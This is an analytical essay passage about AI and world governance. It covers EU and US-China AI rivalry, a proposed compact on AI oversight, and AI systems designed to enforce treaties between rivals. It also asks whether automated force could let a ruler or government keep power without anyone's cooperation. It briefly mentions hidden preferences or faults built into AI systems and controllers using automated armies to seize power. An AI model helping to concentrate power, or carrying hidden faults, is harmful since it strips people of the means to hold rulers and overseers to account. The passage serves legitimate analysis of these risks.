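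The European Union's 27 member countries already share some of their authority, but the EU is also trying to depend less on outsiders. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that the EU plans seven large AI computing centres costing about €30 billion. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. Regional union can therefore make planetary union harder by creating a larger rival.

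The United States and China are further from sharing AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In September 2026, its security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" by training on their outputs, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended the method as a standard technique.

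The restrictions seem to have slowed China without making it give in. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones. Expecting to be cut off also gives a country a strong reason to make its own chips, and TechNode reported in December that the Chinese company DeepSeek was already running one of its models on Huawei's.

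Fear of AI may still push states to cooperate. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The proposal, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, seeks an agreement between states that would leave each to govern itself. Burnham plans to pursue it through the G20, a forum of large economies that cannot make binding law.

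AI might eventually make stronger agreements possible. States often refuse to disarm or give up authority because they cannot trust others to keep their promises later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them and have the power to enforce it. This would address the lack of trust, but each state would first have to be convinced that nobody had built a hidden preference into the systems. It would also have to give them enough military power to defeat any member that changed its mind, which few governments would do voluntarily.

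### Could automated force make resistance irrelevant?

All this resistance works by withholding something rulers want. Villagers withhold rice, officials withhold records, and soldiers can refuse to use force. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to seize the Russian parliament building, but members of an elite KGB unit were unwilling to storm it, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines could grow the food, keep the records and do the fighting, a ruler might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

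A common military rule of thumb, from a 1995 article by the analyst James Quinlivan, is that pacifying a hostile population may take 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. For eight billion people, that is 160 million, about six times as many as the world's armed forces have now. At $50,000 each per year, they would cost $8 trillion annually, or roughly 7% of world output. A ruthless government could probably find the money, but it would have much more trouble finding 160 million people who would reliably fire on their neighbours. Machines could solve this recruitment problem, and if each cost $5,000 a year to run, the annual cost would fall to $0.8 trillion.

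Finnveden and colleagues argue that a government with uncontested economic dominance could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents. It might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could tolerate villagers evading taxes because it would not depend on the revenue. It would also avoid two common causes of past collapses, because no foreign state could invade and AI systems that do not age would not leave a succession crisis.

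This argument seems largely right about a government's ability to stay in power, if AI becomes capable enough. Nationalism could make people hate such a government without enabling them to remove it, and a general strike would achieve little if machines did the work. But governing well takes more than staying in power. Robots could force a family to attend a clinic, but they could not force a frightened mother to describe her symptoms honestly. A ruler who wanted healthy, educated or inventive subjects would still need some cooperation from them. A ruler who wanted only to keep his position might not need it, and people would then have lost their main means of bargaining with him.

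Sabotage and error are more serious threats to his position. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because hackers can attack their systems remotely and governments cannot punish AI agents or inspire real loyalty in them. The point about loyalty is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler who can test, retrain and delete an AI agent does not need it to be loyal or to fear punishment. Tests can still miss a hidden fault, however.

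The point about hacking is stronger. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A single bad update to an automated army could disable it everywhere, or turn it against its owner. Human armies also mutiny, but seldom everywhere at once. A government could guard against this by using several independent systems and installing updates gradually. But each system would need its own controllers, some of whom might use it to seize power.

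The argument may explain how a planetary government could survive, but its largest gap is that it assumes uncontested dominance and so does not explain how such a government could form while its rivals have AI too. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and even a country without the best robots could inflict unbearable damage on an invader if a few of its missiles got through. Private groups also have access to capable AI. Anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot, released its weights in November 2026.

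A large enough lead in AI could change this. For example, one country's AI might find its rivals' submarines and stop their missiles before the rivals could copy the technology. Other governments can foresee that possibility, and the more convincing they find the argument from automated force, the more reason they have to build their own chips, protect their data and resist a dominant power while resistance can still work.
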